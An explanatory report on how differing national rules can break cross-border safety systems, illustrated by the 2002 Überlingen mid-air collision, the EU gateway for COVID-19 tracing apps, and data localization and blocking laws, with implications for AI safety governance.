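# How differing safety rules break systems that cross borders, and which AI safety mechanisms need compatible rules

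## What interoperability means and how different rules break it

Interoperability is the ability of separately run systems to exchange something and use it for its purpose. Telephone networks have it, and so do railways whose trains can run on a neighbour's track. It matters for safety when the people who could prevent a harm depend on information, evidence or instructions from another jurisdiction (a territory or body with authority to make and enforce rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union). Governments are now writing different rules for artificial intelligence. Some of the differences do little more than cost companies money, but others can stop a safety system from working. There is a well-documented case of differing rules doing this in aviation.

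### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M and a Bahraini Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

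Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. The TCAS computer on each aircraft tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If it calculates that one will come too close, it first gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") and then a spoken command to climb or descend, which pilots call a resolution advisory. At that altitude, the command comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

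They did so at Überlingen. But seven seconds before the advisories came, the controller in Zurich, who was responsible for that part of German airspace, had begun telling the Tupolev to descend. Its crew had just started down when they heard "climb, climb". The copilot pointed this out. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, just over half a minute later.

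The BFU found that the documents in force that night gave no single answer on whether a crew should obey the controller or TCAS. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual did too in one passage, but another ranked visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, had warned against such manoeuvres, but in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots left the choice to their "best judgement" and did not cover a controller's instruction that coincided with an advisory. European guidance did cover that case and gave the advisory priority, but neither Russia nor Bahrain belonged to the body that issued it.

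The investigators listed these rules, "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", among the systemic causes of the accident. Another cause was that the controller noticed the danger too late. He was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had taken away his main telephone lines and a visual conflict alert. Either rule could still have worked if it had applied to both crews. The controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well, and if both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

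Two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had nearly collided in January 2001 in circumstances almost identical to those at Überlingen, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an American pilot's account of the accident. Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, and ICAO now does. In May 2004 the BFU also asked for rules that were "uniform, clear and unambiguous", and for equipment that would transmit advisories automatically to controllers.

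### Interoperability and its four layers

The vocabulary for these failures comes largely from public administration. The European Interoperability Framework is a set of non-binding recommendations for EU government bodies whose digital services have to work across borders. The European Commission's *Introduction to the "European Interoperability Framework"* defines interoperability as the ability of organisations to interact towards mutually beneficial goals by sharing information and knowledge through their computer systems. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report with funding from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. They apply it to the methods that let jurisdictions collaborate on a common understanding, interpretation and implementation of AI safety governance. Almost any cooperation between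 regulators fits that definition. The narrower sense, in which the receiver has to get something it can use, makes it easier to tell when a system has failed.

The European Commission's *Interoperability layers* defines the framework's four layers of interoperability. The Commission had tax offices and population registers in mind, but the Überlingen collision provides an example of each layer.

Technical interoperability concerns the applications and infrastructure that link systems, such as interfaces and communication protocols. This layer worked at Überlingen, where the two TCAS computers exchanged signals and issued complementary advisories simultaneously.

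Semantic interoperability means that information keeps its format and meaning when it is exchanged or, as the Commission puts it, that "what is sent is what is understood". Semantic interoperability was weak in this case because a German air traffic regulation described the output of collision-avoidance equipment as "recommendations", so one pilot could take "climb, climb" as an order and another as advice. The BFU objected that the system makes sense only if every crew treats an advisory as an instruction to follow at once.

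Organisational interoperability is the alignment of working processes, responsibilities and expectations. Zurich's technicians switched off the main telephone system that night for maintenance. The centre's manual called for a warning to neighbouring control centres, but nobody in particular was responsible for giving it, and the neighbouring centres were not warned.

Legal interoperability means that organisations under different laws and policies can work together. In 2002, aviation lacked a clear rule, binding on every crew, about whose command prevailed when commands conflicted.

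The recitals of the European Union's *Interoperable Europe Act* (2024) describe legal interoperability as a catalyst for the other three layers, and the Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on cross-border exchange before they impose binding requirements on digital services of this kind. Überlingen supports this emphasis on law, since the technical coordination there was faultless and no one survived. The four layers will probably last, since the *Next Generation EIF Blueprint* (2025), a draft for the framework's successor by the Informal Commission Expert Group on the Next Generation EIF, keeps all of them. The revision was still under way in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Highlights from the fourth Interoperable Europe Board meeting* (2026).

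### Conflicting and cumulative rules

Two rules can differ without conflicting. Each rule defines a set of actions that comply with it, and a company subject to rules A and B can obey both only by choosing an action that is in both sets (A ∩ B). If such an action exists, the rules are cumulative, and the company can comply with both, though it may have to do the work twice or meet the stricter of the two. If no such action exists (A ∩ B = ∅), the rules conflict, and the company will have to break at least one of them.

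Suppose country A requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and country B requires a report within 15 days. A company that reports to both countries within 72 hours complies with both rules. Adding more countries with their own deadlines would not change this, because reporting everywhere by the shortest deadline meets all of them. A deadline can conflict with another rule only if that rule sets an earliest time for reporting. Suppose B also forbids companies to tell any foreign authority about an incident until B's security agency has had five days to review it. The company then cannot comply with both countries' laws, because B bars it from reporting to A until at least 120 hours after discovery, and A's deadline is still 72 hours.

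Record-keeping produces conflicts more readily. Suppose A requires a company to keep its AI system's logs for at least twelve months, and B requires it to delete them within one month. No retention period satisfies both rules, but the conflict may be narrower depending on what each rule covers. If B's rule applies only to personal data, the company can strip out the names and keep the rest. If each country's rule applies only to its own residents, the company can keep two sets of logs, and the rules conflict only over records that both cover, such as a conversation between a user in A and a user in B. Leaving one country would also solve the company's legal problem, but it may cut off the exchange that kept people safe, so rules that a company can satisfy only by leaving still count as conflicting.

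Rules that are compatible in pairs can still conflict when all of them apply. Suppose a company may hold a log in only one place, and country A accepts storage in A or B, country B accepts B or C, and country C accepts C or A. Any two of these rules have a location in common, but all three together have none. The rules must also overlap on actions that a company can actually carry out. Two rules may be compatible on paper but impossible to follow together, as when one sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and the other requires every report to contain a full explanation of the cause.

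By this test, much of what people call conflict in AI regulation is cumulative, meaning that a developer can obey all the rules at once. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that might violate US state laws "permitting broader biometric data collection" by complying with the EU's strict data rules. The developer can obey both by following the EU's rule, because a law that permits more collection does not forbid collecting less. The paper's other example, a mandatory security review before export to China, adds a step and perhaps a long wait. It becomes a conflict only if passing the review requires something that another country prohibits.

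### Four ways a link fails

The set test shows whether one party can obey all the rules that apply to it, but not whether the exchange between two parties works. The Boeing's crew complied with their own manual, but they could not make the Tupolev's crew read the situation the same way. Such exchanges fail in four ways, and the remedy for one often does not fix another.

Sometimes there is no connection at all. At 21:33:24, about two minutes before the collision, an alert in the German control centre at Karlsruhe showed the two aircraft converging. The controller there tried to phone Zurich while there was still time to act, but could not get through. Between governments, the equivalent is a regulator who learns of a danger but has no counterpart to call, or a set of national systems that are not linked, such as Europe's COVID-19 tracing apps before an EU gateway connected them.

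Loss of meaning is harder to spot because the data still arrives. If one country grades incidents from 1 (worst) to 5 (mildest) and its neighbour grades them from 1 (mildest) to 5 (worst), a file can pass between their databases without an error message and still rank the worst incidents as the mildest. Agreeing on terms does not remove the problem. Chin and colleagues point out that terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universal definition, and that even parties that have adopted a shared vocabulary interpret them differently depending on their legal and institutional setting.

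Delay means that the message arrives intact but too late to be useful. ICAO had instructed controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, so the protection depended on a timely radio call. The Boeing's crew made theirs 23 seconds after the advisory and 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller missed it because another aircraft was calling on a different frequency. The BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction by then even if he had heard the call. How much delay is acceptable depends on how fast the harm develops. An hour's delay would make a collision warning useless but would hardly matter for an annual statistical return.

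The remaining failure is a legal block, in which the law forbids a transfer even though the channel works, both sides understand the data and there is enough time. The European Commission lists geographical restrictions on the use and storage of data among the barriers that governments should look for when they screen their legislation. Such restrictions are a form of data localization, which is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a territory, or a limit on sending it abroad. A legal block can occur even when countries' rules do not conflict. If country A forbids an export and country B hopes to receive the data but does not require it, the company can comply with both countries' rules by sending nothing, but B does not receive the warning.

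These failures are different from compliance cost, which gets most of the attention in writing about AI regulation. A company that reports the same incident to five governments on five different forms wastes its employees' time, but all five governments get the facts. Faveri and colleagues cite an estimate by APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 per cent a year. That estimate is about trade and does not measure how many people fragmented rules leave unprotected. Compliance cost becomes a safety problem when it degrades the information governments receive, for example when a small company files late or sparse reports because it cannot afford to write good ones.

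Companies may also move to wherever the rules are laxest. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student's post, mentions firms that exploit permissive jurisdictions while reaching restrictive ones through intermediaries. This can leave people less protected. A common data format or a better channel would not help, because the problem is how little the lax jurisdiction requires. Solving it would take a shared minimum standard, or strict countries applying their rules to whatever enters their market.

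### When a mechanism needs compatible rules

This suggests that a safety mechanism needs compatible rules when its protection depends on something crossing a border and being usable there.

Many safety rules work without compatible rules elsewhere. If a city requires a human official to review every case before an AI system refuses someone housing benefit, that requirement protects its residents whatever rule the next city has, if any. But a warning about a dangerous fault in a model used in forty countries needs to reach authorities in all of them. If the company tells only its home government, people in the other thirty-nine countries stay exposed until someone passes the warning on in a form their own authorities can act on.

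Dependence comes in degrees. If a country can produce the same evidence at a reasonable cost, foreign evidence is a convenience. If only one country has access to the model, the laboratory or the victims, the others depend heavily on that country. The test also suits the parts of a mechanism better than the whole. TCAS required every crew in the world to respond to an advisory in the same way, and the BFU thought only one procedure could be permissible at that point. TCAS did not require all airlines to roster their pilots alike or all countries to run their control centres alike.

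Compatible rules need not be identical. Harmonisation, which replaces differing rules with one common rule, is the most demanding way to make them compatible. Mutual recognition is less demanding because countries keep their own rules and accept each other's tests or approvals. A gateway is less demanding still because it passes data between national systems while each keeps its own design. Chin and colleagues describe legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. The European Commission recommends agreements that are only as detailed as they need to be and leave each body as much autonomy as feasible.

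### The case for and against different rules

There are good reasons to leave rules different where the test allows it. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and if several countries try different approaches, all of them can learn from the results. Chin and colleagues base their comparison of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom on this idea, which they call regulatory learning. Countries also differ in their courts, their public services and what their citizens will accept, so a rule that suits one may work badly in another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that fragmentation "is not a failure" and expects governance to develop where people use AI, in banks, laboratories, city governments and hospitals. This forecast is plausible, but it does not show that a patchwork of rules makes people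 safer. Different rules also keep one mistake from affecting every country. If all countries adopt the same threshold for deciding which models need testing, and that threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape testing everywhere.

On the other side, Faveri and colleagues argue that incoherent rules burden start-ups and smaller firms most, which gives large firms an advantage, and that users cannot confidently rely on AI applications when safety and privacy rules vary widely between places. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence for the claim about users, but the point about small firms is hard to dispute, because much of the cost of reading a foreign statute is the same whatever the size of the company. Even so, they ask for coherent rules rather than uniform ones, which countries could achieve by, for example, referring to the same international standards in their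 national laws.

The argument from experiment also requires some interoperability, because countries can learn from each other's rules only if their records of what happened are comparable. If two countries try different rules and count incidents in different ways, neither can tell whose rule worked better.

The Überlingen collision shows that the argument about a single point of error has a limit too. TCAS exists because controllers make mistakes, and an independent second safeguard is a sensible precaution. Either safeguard could have prevented the collision that night, but they gave opposite commands to the same crew, and the rules were unclear about which one took priority. Duplication helps when the safeguards don't interfere with each other. Ten governments that each test the same AI model are less likely to miss a flaw than one government is, but if each orders the developer to change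 the same safeguard in a conflicting way, the developer cannot obey all of them with a single version of the model.

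## The EU gateway between national COVID-19 tracing apps

When COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, health workers traced contacts by asking patients whom they had been near, then phoning those people and telling them to test or isolate. This was slow, and patients could not name strangers they had sat near. Governments therefore commissioned smartphone apps to record such encounters automatically. Each country ran its own app and server, and at first the servers did not exchange data. A Dutch commuter could work all week beside an infected German colleague and get no warning, even if both used their national apps.

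From the autumn of 2020, an EU gateway connected many of these systems. It linked 19 countries at its peak, but it could not include France, and some of the data changed as it passed between countries. Researchers in Dublin recorded those changes by copying the national servers' published data every hour for three years.

### How the phones detected contacts

Most European apps had a decentralised design, in which the phones themselves worked out who had met whom. Ó Lionáird (2024), in *Tracking Keys in COVID Tracking Apps*, a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, describes the version that Apple and Google built. Once a day, the phone generates a random 16-byte number called a key, which it keeps for 14 days. From the day's key k it computes short-lived codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth to phones nearby. A key normally covers 144 intervals of ten minutes, so the possible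 codes are

c_i = F(k, i), for i = 1, 2, …, 144

where F is a cryptographic function. Anyone who has k can compute all 144 codes, but nobody can work backwards from a code to k, or tell from two codes that they came from the same phone. Each phone stores the codes it hears.

If a user tests positive and reports it in the app, the phone sends its stored keys to the national server, which publishes them. Other phones download the keys, compute the codes from them and check for matches among the codes they have received. A phone that finds a match warns its owner. The server holds the keys of infected users but no record of whom they met.

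France chose a centralised design for its app, StopCovid, later renamed TousAntiCovid. A government server issued the codes that each phone broadcast. When a user tested positive, their phone sent the server the codes it had received from nearby phones. In a decentralised app, the phone would have sent its own keys instead. The server could match the received codes to the accounts it had issued them to, and warn those users when their phones next checked in. The accounts were pseudonymous, but the server still held a record of which ones had been near an infected person.

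### Two views of privacy

The main argument for decentralisation was that a state should not hold a map of its citizens' encounters, because a later government or a hacker could misuse it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered the decentralised design the closest fit with data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more data than a task requires. *L'App unique*, a June 2020 news report by Fanta, contrasts this with the French government's position that knowing about contacts helped health authorities fight the pandemic.

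The centralised design also had a privacy argument in its favour. A decentralised system publishes infected users' keys for anyone to download. Someone who records when and where their phone received each code can later compare those records with the published keys. If only one other person was in the room at the time, a match reveals that this person is infected. In the French system, only the server could make that comparison. The better design therefore depends on whether people have more reason to fear the state, from which the decentralised design protects contacts, or other users, from whom the centralised design protects patients.

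### Why no gateway could join the two designs

Suppose Anna, who used the German app, sat next to Benoît, who used the French one, on a train from Paris to Frankfurt. Their phones would not have recorded the meeting, because the two apps broadcast different kinds of Bluetooth signal. Now suppose engineers had solved that problem, and each phone had stored the other's codes.

If Anna tests positive, Germany publishes her keys. The codes Benoît's phone has received are on his phone and not on the French server, because he has not reported an infection. His phone could check the codes against Anna's keys itself, but then the French app would be decentralised for foreign contacts, and the French authorities would learn nothing about those contacts. Or his phone could send its list to the server, but then the server would hold the contacts of a healthy person, which even the French design did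 not require.

If Benoît tests positive, his phone sends Anna's codes to the French server, which does not recognise them because it did not issue them. The German server cannot identify her either, because Anna is healthy and her keys have never left her phone. Anna could upload her keys so that a server could identify her, but the German design was meant to spare users this. Alternatively, France could publish the codes it had issued to Benoît, but this would reveal to every phone in Europe information that France had deliberately kept on its server.

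Any conversion of data between the two kinds of app would have changed who learned about a contact, unlike a simple conversion between file formats. Fanta reports that privacy advocates objected to any exchange for this reason, arguing that it would combine the disadvantages of both kinds of app.

### Apple, Google and the DESIRE proposal

Two American companies, Apple and Google, settled the choice between centralised and decentralised apps for most countries. In April 2020 they announced that they would build decentralised tracing into their operating systems. iPhones did not let ordinary apps use Bluetooth freely in the background, and Apple relaxed this only for apps that used the joint system. A government that wanted a centralised app therefore had to accept that the app would miss contacts. By mid-June, according to Fanta, six EU countries had launched apps on the Apple-Google system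 and eleven more planned to.

Ó Lionáird notes that researchers criticised Apple and Google's system as closed, and that some thought the centralised designs it deterred might have been more effective and more ethical. But because of the system, phones all over Europe generated keys in the same way. In the previous section's terms, Apple and Google had harmonised the technical layer. The EU gateway could leave national systems so much freedom because it was built on that common rule, and it would have been far harder to build if it had needed to connect twenty unrelated Bluetooth protocols.

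Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute that helped design France's protocol, proposed a compromise called DESIRE in May 2020. In DESIRE, phones generate their own codes, and each encounter produces a secret that only the two phones share. One phone picks a secret number x and broadcasts gˣ, and the other picks y and broadcasts gʸ. Each can compute gˣʸ from its own secret and the other's broadcast, but an eavesdropper who hears both broadcasts cannot. The phones turn this shared value into tokens for that encounter. An infected user sends their tokens to a server, and other phones query the server to check whether any of their own tokens match.

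DESIRE would have left the matching and the risk assessment with the health authority, as France wanted, without a server that issued everyone's codes and without publishing patients' keys. But it was a new common rule and could not connect the existing apps, which countries kept. Adopting it would have required every country to replace the codes its phones broadcast, and Apple and Google to change their operating systems again.

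### France and Hungary remain outside

On 16 June 2020, the European Commission published technical specifications for linking national apps and limited the exchange to decentralised ones. A month earlier, Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager had warned members of the European Parliament that people could not travel unless the apps worked together. But Fanta found that the Commission had not asked France to change its app's centralised design and could not estimate when the app might join. Commission officials began to emphasise manual tracing instead. France borders Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain, which all later joined the gateway, but its app could not exchange warnings with theirs.

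The European Commission's list of national apps classes the French and Hungarian apps as unable to exchange data with others, even potentially, and gives no reason for either. The reason is clear for France, but there is little evidence about Hungary. Cullen International's *COVID-19 latest developments on contact tracing apps in Europe* (2020) lists only France and Bulgaria as centralised, and the Commission's list includes no Bulgarian app. The Dublin researchers believed for a year and a half that they were collecting Hungarian keys, until they discovered in April 2022 that the data was Croatian.

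### The route of one key

The eHealth Network's *European Proximity Tracing* (2020) sets out how the gateway was to work. The network, a voluntary body of the national authorities responsible for digital health, adopted the specification by consensus.

Her phone sends the German server up to 14 daily keys. Each key comes with its start time, the period it covers, a risk level, the type of diagnosis and the number of days since her symptoms began. The phone also sends a list of the countries she has visited. The German server adds Germany as the country of origin and signs the data, which it uploads to the gateway with other users' keys every couple of hours.

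The gateway checked the certificate that identified the German server, sorted the keys into batches and stored them for 14 days. The designers chose storage over immediate forwarding because a receiving server that was out of service would have missed the data. Storage also let each country download keys when it liked, and a country that joined late could collect the previous two weeks' keys at once. Since a patient's oldest key could already be 14 days old when it arrived, the gateway could hold keys up to 28 days old.

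The Dutch server checks the gateway for new keys at intervals, or registers to be notified when a batch arrives. It downloads all the keys except those the Netherlands uploaded, filters them, repackages them in the format that Dutch phones expect, and signs and publishes the file. Phones in Amsterdam download Anna's keys and look for matches, just as they do with a Dutch patient's keys, and a person who was near her gets a warning from the Dutch app. The gateway holds the keys of infected people and the countries they visited, but it never receives their names or a record of whom they met.

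The system also needed a legal basis. In July 2020 the Commission adopted rules on handling personal data in the gateway. The rules made the participating states jointly responsible for the data, which the Commission processed on their behalf.

### What each country decided for itself

The design restricted national apps only in the format of the exchange, which the eHealth Network presented as a strength. Each national server converted and filtered the data as its government saw fit, and could reject all keys from a particular country or of a particular kind. This made the gateway easy to join, but it also meant that a key could arrive intact and still have a different effect in each country.

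An app could work out the list of countries a user had visited from mobile network data, or ask the user to type it in. Phones could not exchange country codes when they came near each other, because the network feared people would use such a feature to build "foreigner scanners". If Anna forgot to enter the Netherlands, and the Dutch server passed on only keys marked with the Netherlands, then even with every server working as designed, nobody she met in Amsterdam would get a warning.

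The format also had labels for the type of diagnosis, including a confirmed test, a clinical diagnosis, a self-report and an unknown type, but the network noted that a Europe-wide standard would need a more detailed definition. One country could warn people based on a self-report while its neighbour discarded the same key.

The risk level was meant to show how infectious the patient had probably been. Early versions of the Apple-Google format gave it a scale of 1 to 8 and left each health authority to decide what the numbers meant. The eHealth Network described the field as "not yet supported" and allowed countries to overwrite it with a single fixed value, so that it was less likely to leak data or be misread. A receiving country therefore had good reason not to rely on the field, although the network did not explicitly tell countries to ignore it.

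### A key traced from Ireland to Poland

In June 2020, Doug Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin began collecting data that show what happened in practice. Their scripts copied the published files of national and regional servers once an hour until September 2023. The collection covers 32 regions, including most of the countries on the gateway, the nations of the United Kingdom and several US states. Ó Lionáird reduced its 27,850 hourly snapshots to a searchable database and counted 143,521,117 unique keys.

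That figure is not a count of patients, because one patient could upload 14 keys and some regions published fake ones, apparently to protect the privacy of real users. The figure does show how widely keys travelled. The database holds 58.4 million key records from Malta's server. Malta has about half a million inhabitants, so nearly all of those keys must have come from abroad or been fake.

Ó Lionáird followed a few keys from server to server. One of them, which a phone generated for 11 March 2022, appeared on ten national servers:

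| Country | First seen on the national server | Hours after Ireland | Risk level | Type of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 13 March, 21:00 | 0 | 8 | Confirmed test |
| Germany | 13 March, 21:00 | 0 | 8 | Confirmed test |
| Netherlands | 13 March, 21:00 | 0 | 3 | Confirmed test |
| Croatia | 14 March, 00:00 | 3 | 8 | Confirmed test |
| Finland | 14 March, 03:00 | 6 | 6 | Confirmed test |
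| Spain | 14 March, 06:00 | 9 | 8 | Unknown |
| Malta | 14 March, 14:00 | 17 | 8 | Unknown |
| Latvia | 14 March, 18:00 | 21 | 1 | Unknown |
| Belgium | 15 March, 02:00 | 29 | 8 | Confirmed test |
| Poland | 16 March, 02:00 | 53 | 8 | Unknown |

The key is the same in all ten places, but the information attached to it differs. Latvia published it with the lowest risk level on the original scale and Ireland with the highest. Four countries received the key labelled as a confirmed test but published it with an unknown diagnosis type. This is the loss of meaning defined in the previous section. Across the database, nearly a third of the regions labelled every key "unknown", and only Belgium, Germany and Slovenia consistently used five of the six labels.

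The key appeared in Ireland at 21:00 on 13 March and in Poland 53 hours later, at 02:00 on 16 March, though Ó Lionáird gives the delay as three days. The delay before it appeared in Ireland was longer, at 69 hours, because the patient first had to get a test result and report it. A person in Poland who had met the patient on 11 March could not have received a warning until four or five days after the meeting. The Omicron variant was dominant by then, and its symptoms typically appeared about three days after infection, so for many contacts the warning would have come too late to stop them infecting others.

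Other keys in the dissertation were shared more successfully. One from October 2020 passed from Northern Ireland to Ireland in two hours, through an arrangement between two health authorities whose apps came from the same developer. Another, from April 2023, reached the servers of four US states within 12 hours, with the same risk level and diagnosis type in each.

The table shows that ten servers published one key with four different risk levels, and that one server was more than two days behind the first. This does not establish the typical delay, because Ó Lionáird picked the key as an illustration and did not measure a sample. The key's Irish origin is an inference. Germany and the Netherlands published it within the same hour, and the times recorded in the files do not settle the order, because the Spanish and Maltese files are dated 11 March, two days before the key appeared on any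 server. Fake keys were also in circulation, so the key may not have come from a real patient. The changed risk levels do not show that any phone misjudged a risk, because the specification allowed countries to overwrite the field, and a national app might have ignored it or applied its own rules.

### How much the gateway carried

Sources disagree about when the gateway started. The European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps* dates the service to October 2020, but its timeline shows the first six countries exchanging data from 12 November. The European Court of Auditors' audit of the EU's pandemic travel tools, *Instrumente zur Reiseerleichterung in der EU während der COVID-19-Pandemie* (2023), puts the official start on 19 October 2020, with three countries. These were probably Germany, Ireland and Italy, which Cullen International lists in the first batch. The auditors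 count six connected countries by mid-November, so the Commission's November date seems to mark when the first group was complete. In June the Commission had promised a working gateway within three weeks, in time for the summer holidays, but it started more than three months after that deadline.

Other countries joined one at a time until July 2021, when Estonia brought the total to 18 EU members and Norway. Portugal and Switzerland also had apps on the Apple-Google system but do not appear on the Commission's list, so compatible technology did not guarantee a connection. Traffic peaked in March 2022, when countries uploaded more than 700,000 keys in a single day. Each patient had up to 14 keys, so these came from at least 50,000 people. The designers had allowed for about two million keys a day, so capacity was not the problem.

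By then countries were already leaving. Many had launched their apps under temporary laws, and when a law expired or a government withdrew its app, the connection ended. The Dublin survey found the last Irish keys on 24 March 2022, eleven days after Ireland published the key shown in the table, and the last Polish keys a week later. The remaining countries had disconnected by February 2023, and the gateway closed.

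The auditors thought the Commission had built the gateway quickly and securely, with €16.8 million of EU money, but that the gateway did not have its intended effect because too few people used it. German users accounted for 83 per cent of the keys uploaded by May 2022, and Danish users for another 9 per cent. By the auditors' figures, downloads of the national app ranged from 56 per cent of the population in Finland to 3 per cent in Croatia. The EU COVID certificate, by contrast, was used in all 27 member states.

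Low uptake is especially damaging to a contact-tracing system because both people in an encounter need an app. If having an app makes no difference to whom people meet, the chance that both have one is the product of the two countries' uptake rates. Uptake was 34 per cent in Germany and 31 per cent in the Netherlands, so both people would have had an app in about one in ten encounters between residents of the two countries. For Ireland (50 per cent) and Poland (5 per cent), the figure is one in forty. These are upper limits, since some people who downloaded an app never switched it on, and some who tested positive did not report it. At these rates, even a gateway with no delay and no loss of meaning would have missed most cross-border contacts.

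Even the number of downloads is uncertain. The auditors counted 74 million in the EU by October 2021, while the Commission reports 206 million across the participating countries at about the same time. The Commission also reports tens of millions of active users, but the auditors found no EU-wide statistics on how many people used the apps.

### The weak evidence of an effect on the epidemic

The Commission describes the apps as an effective tool that helped break chains of infection and save lives. It also paid for an evaluation, and the results that it and others cite are more modest. The evaluation, *Digital contact tracing study* (Prodan, Birov and colleagues, 2022), compared the apps of 27 countries, including Switzerland. It was carried out for the consultancy empirica between January and September 2022.

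The Commission's summary of the study reports that cooperation between countries made several national apps cheaper to build and run, but does not give the amount saved. European Data Journalism Network's *EU Track and Trace* estimates that governments invested more than €100 million in apps. Germany had spent €67.45 million of this, about four times the EU funding for the gateway.

Tjon-A-Meeuw, writing for the University of Zurich, where one of the study's co-authors works, summarises the results as suggesting that app warnings could raise testing rates and shorten the time to a test in some countries. This health benefit is plausible, but it is not a direct measure of infections prevented. The study, as quoted by Ó Lionáird, describes health authorities' own evaluations as "rather few" and lacking "standardised assessment methods".

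Independent reviews are no more conclusive. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps*, an early survey of the evidence, found contradictory results and methods so different that comparison was difficult or impossible. Ó Lionáird cites a January 2024 review of about two dozen earlier reviews, which judged most of them to be of low quality. The Mirovni inštitut, a Slovenian research institute, presents an investigation by civil liberties groups in nine EU countries, which concluded that the apps probably had a negligible effect on the pandemic, if any. Those groups campaign on privacy, so they have an interest in the related claim that governments unfairly blamed privacy-friendly design for the apps' failure. But the governments have not produced good evidence to the contrary.

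The decentralised design partly explains this gap. Because phones did the matching, no server had a list of the people who received a warning. Researchers had to estimate the effect from surveys, testing records and whatever statistics each country chose to collect, and they had no common method for doing so. None of the published findings separates cross-border warnings from the rest, so nobody can say how many infections the gateway itself prevented.

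## Data laws that stop safety information at the border

The tracing gateway could run because the European Commission gave it a legal basis and because a key revealed little about the person behind it. Most safety information reveals more. A report of a cyberattack may name an account holder, and a record of a medical error contains a diagnosis. Privacy and national security laws restrict where such information may go, which can cause the kind of legal block described in the first section.

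### Three kinds of law

Some data localization laws require companies to keep data in the country, while others let it leave if the sender meets certain conditions. Blocking laws forbid companies from giving data to foreign courts or officials without permission. Because blocking laws depend on who requests the data, they can apply even when a company may freely send the same data to its own offices abroad.

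| | Duty to keep data at home | Conditions on sending data abroad | Limits on handing data to foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No general duty, but France requires certified hosts of health data to store it in the European Economic Area | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an approved destination, approved contract terms or a narrow exception | Under GDPR Article 48, foreign orders have no force without an international agreement |
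| China | Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and "important" data in China | A security assessment, standard contract or certificate, depending on the data | Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires official approval |
| United States | No general duty, but defence contracts often impose one | A 2025 rule limits access to bulk sensitive data from six countries | The Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving message contents to foreign governments, except under an agreement |

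The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data is the newest of the export conditions. It took effect in April 2025 and covers six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Companies may not sell or license bulk sensitive data about Americans to people or firms tied to those countries. Suppliers, employees and investors with such ties may access the data only under set security measures. "Bulk" means data on more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule applies even if the company has encrypted the data or removed the names.

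China relaxed its rules in March 2024, so most companies can now export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any procedure. They need a security assessment by the national internet regulator if the data covers more than a million people, or more than 10,000 if it is sensitive. Exports of "important data", which covers information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, always need this assessment.

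### A US order for emails stored in Frankfurt

Suppose US prosecutors are investigating a man in Munich who sells software for attacking hospitals. They want the emails in his account with an American provider, whose Irish subsidiary stores them in Frankfurt. A US judge issues a warrant, and the prosecutors serve it on the parent company in California.

Before 2018, a US company could argue that a US warrant did not reach data stored abroad. Microsoft argued this over emails stored in Dublin, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Keeping emails on a server in Frankfurt therefore does not exempt a US parent company from handing them over unless it really cannot access them, for example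 because the customer holds the only encryption key.

European law governs the subsidiary. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a narrower reading of Article 48 than the ban on obeying foreign orders that lawyers often describe. A foreign order has no automatic force in the EU, so the warrant does not oblige the subsidiary to do anything. Article 48 does not cover this case, because the prosecutors addressed the warrant to the parent company in their own country, and the parent then asked its subsidiary for the emails. But sending the emails to California is still a transfer of personal data, and every transfer has to pass a two-step test.

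The company needs a legal basis for disclosing the emails and a separate ground for sending them out of the EU. The European Data Protection Board rules out or narrows most of the possible bases for disclosure. A foreign request is not a legal basis in itself, and consent is usually unsuitable when a state is using its powers. A company's own legitimate interests can justify disclosure only in exceptional circumstances, and in one earlier case the Board thought users' rights would outweigh a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties. For the transfer, the company might rely on the Commission's decision that certified US firms protect data adequately. It might also use an exception for important public interests, though the Board wants companies to use such exceptions only for occasional transfers.

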